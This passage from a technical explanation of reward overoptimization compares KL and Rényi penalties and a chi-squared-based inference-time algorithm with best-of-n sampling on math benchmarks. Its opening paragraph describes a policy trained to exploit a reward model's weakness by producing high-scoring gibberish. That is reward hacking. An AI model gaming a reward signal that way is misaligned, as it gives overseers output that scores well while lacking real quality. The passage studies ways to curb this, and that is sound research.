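In a second test, the heavy tail came from a real weakness in a widely used reward model instead of being added artificially, which makes the result more relevant to practice. Zhang and colleagues used TOMPA, the attack that finds high-scoring gibberish, to train a policy to exploit the reward model, and compared KL with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. The target model's scores had a heavier upper tail under KL than under the Rényi penalties, and extreme scores were least pronounced at order 4. A separate reward model's score rose and then fell under KL, whereas both models' scores rose together and then levelled off under the Rényi penalties. But β was again 1 throughout, and the separate reward model could have weaknesses of its own.

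### A chi-squared penalty without training

A chi-squared penalty can also guide the choice among sampled responses without changing the model. In their work on best-of-n sampling, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm that does this. It aims to sample from the optimal policy under a pure chi-squared penalty. As before, that policy's density ratio is w = max(0, (U − λ)/β).

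The algorithm draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them, and finds the threshold λ at which the average of w over the sample is 1. It then goes through the responses in turn, accepting each with probability w/M, and returns the first one it accepts. Here M is the value of w for the highest possible score.

In the three-response example with β = 0.25, λ is 0.45 and M is 14.2. InferenceTimePessimism never accepts A, accepts B 15% of the time and always accepts C, the overrated response. It needs about 14 draws on average and returns C 14% of the time. Best-of-16 returns C 15% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns it almost every time. InferenceTimePessimism keeps returning C 14% of the time however many responses it is allowed to draw, because β, rather than the number of draws, determines how hard it optimizes. The same method would be impractical with a KL penalty, because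 the number of draws needed would grow like e^(R/β) instead of R/β, where R is the range of the rewards.

With the best β, the shortfall in true reward is within a constant factor of √(C·ε²), the smallest shortfall any algorithm can guarantee, where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the reward model's typical error. Best-of-n with the best n has a weaker guarantee, of order (C·ε²)^(1/3) up to a logarithmic factor. For ε = 0.01 and C = 2, the two expressions are 0.014 and 0.058.

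The main experiments used mathematics and chemistry questions with known answers, so no model had to stand in for a human judge. For each question, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew samples from them. The table adds the new algorithm ("pessimism") to the previous section's best-of-n figures for the relative change in Mistral 7B's accuracy, with up to 8,192 answers for each method:

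| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimism | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| based on Gemma 2, 2 billion | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| based on Llama 3, 3 billion | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism turned a loss into a small gain. With ArmoRM, it reduced the improvement, and on GSM8K the difference is well outside the margin of error. Huang and colleagues note that pessimism can be too cautious when a reward model already scores wrong answers low. A small enough β should have come close to best-of-n, so they probably did not try values that low.

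Three other small models gave broadly similar results on GSM8K. Pessimism did better with the weakest reward model and equally well or slightly worse with the best. On the college-level questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the margins of error were too wide to tell the methods apart.

The comparison favours the pessimistic algorithm in one respect, because it uses the best β for each case while best-of-n always uses n = 8,192. Huang and colleagues say that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well. The algorithm's advantage is that users don't have to choose n. Its accuracy generally rose or stayed flat as n grew, except for a small dip at low values of β, where it sometimes accepted no responses and fell back on best-of-n.

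They suspect that its advantage is hard to see on questions with right-or-wrong answers. The ideal policy for such questions raises every correct answer's probability by the same factor, so its largest density ratio equals its average one, and best-of-n then has nearly the best possible guarantee. They expect a larger difference where quality comes in degrees, as when someone judges a whole proof instead of its final answer. They also tried AlpacaEval 2, which uses open-ended requests, but with only 128 prompts and five repetitions, the results were too noisy to show which method was better.
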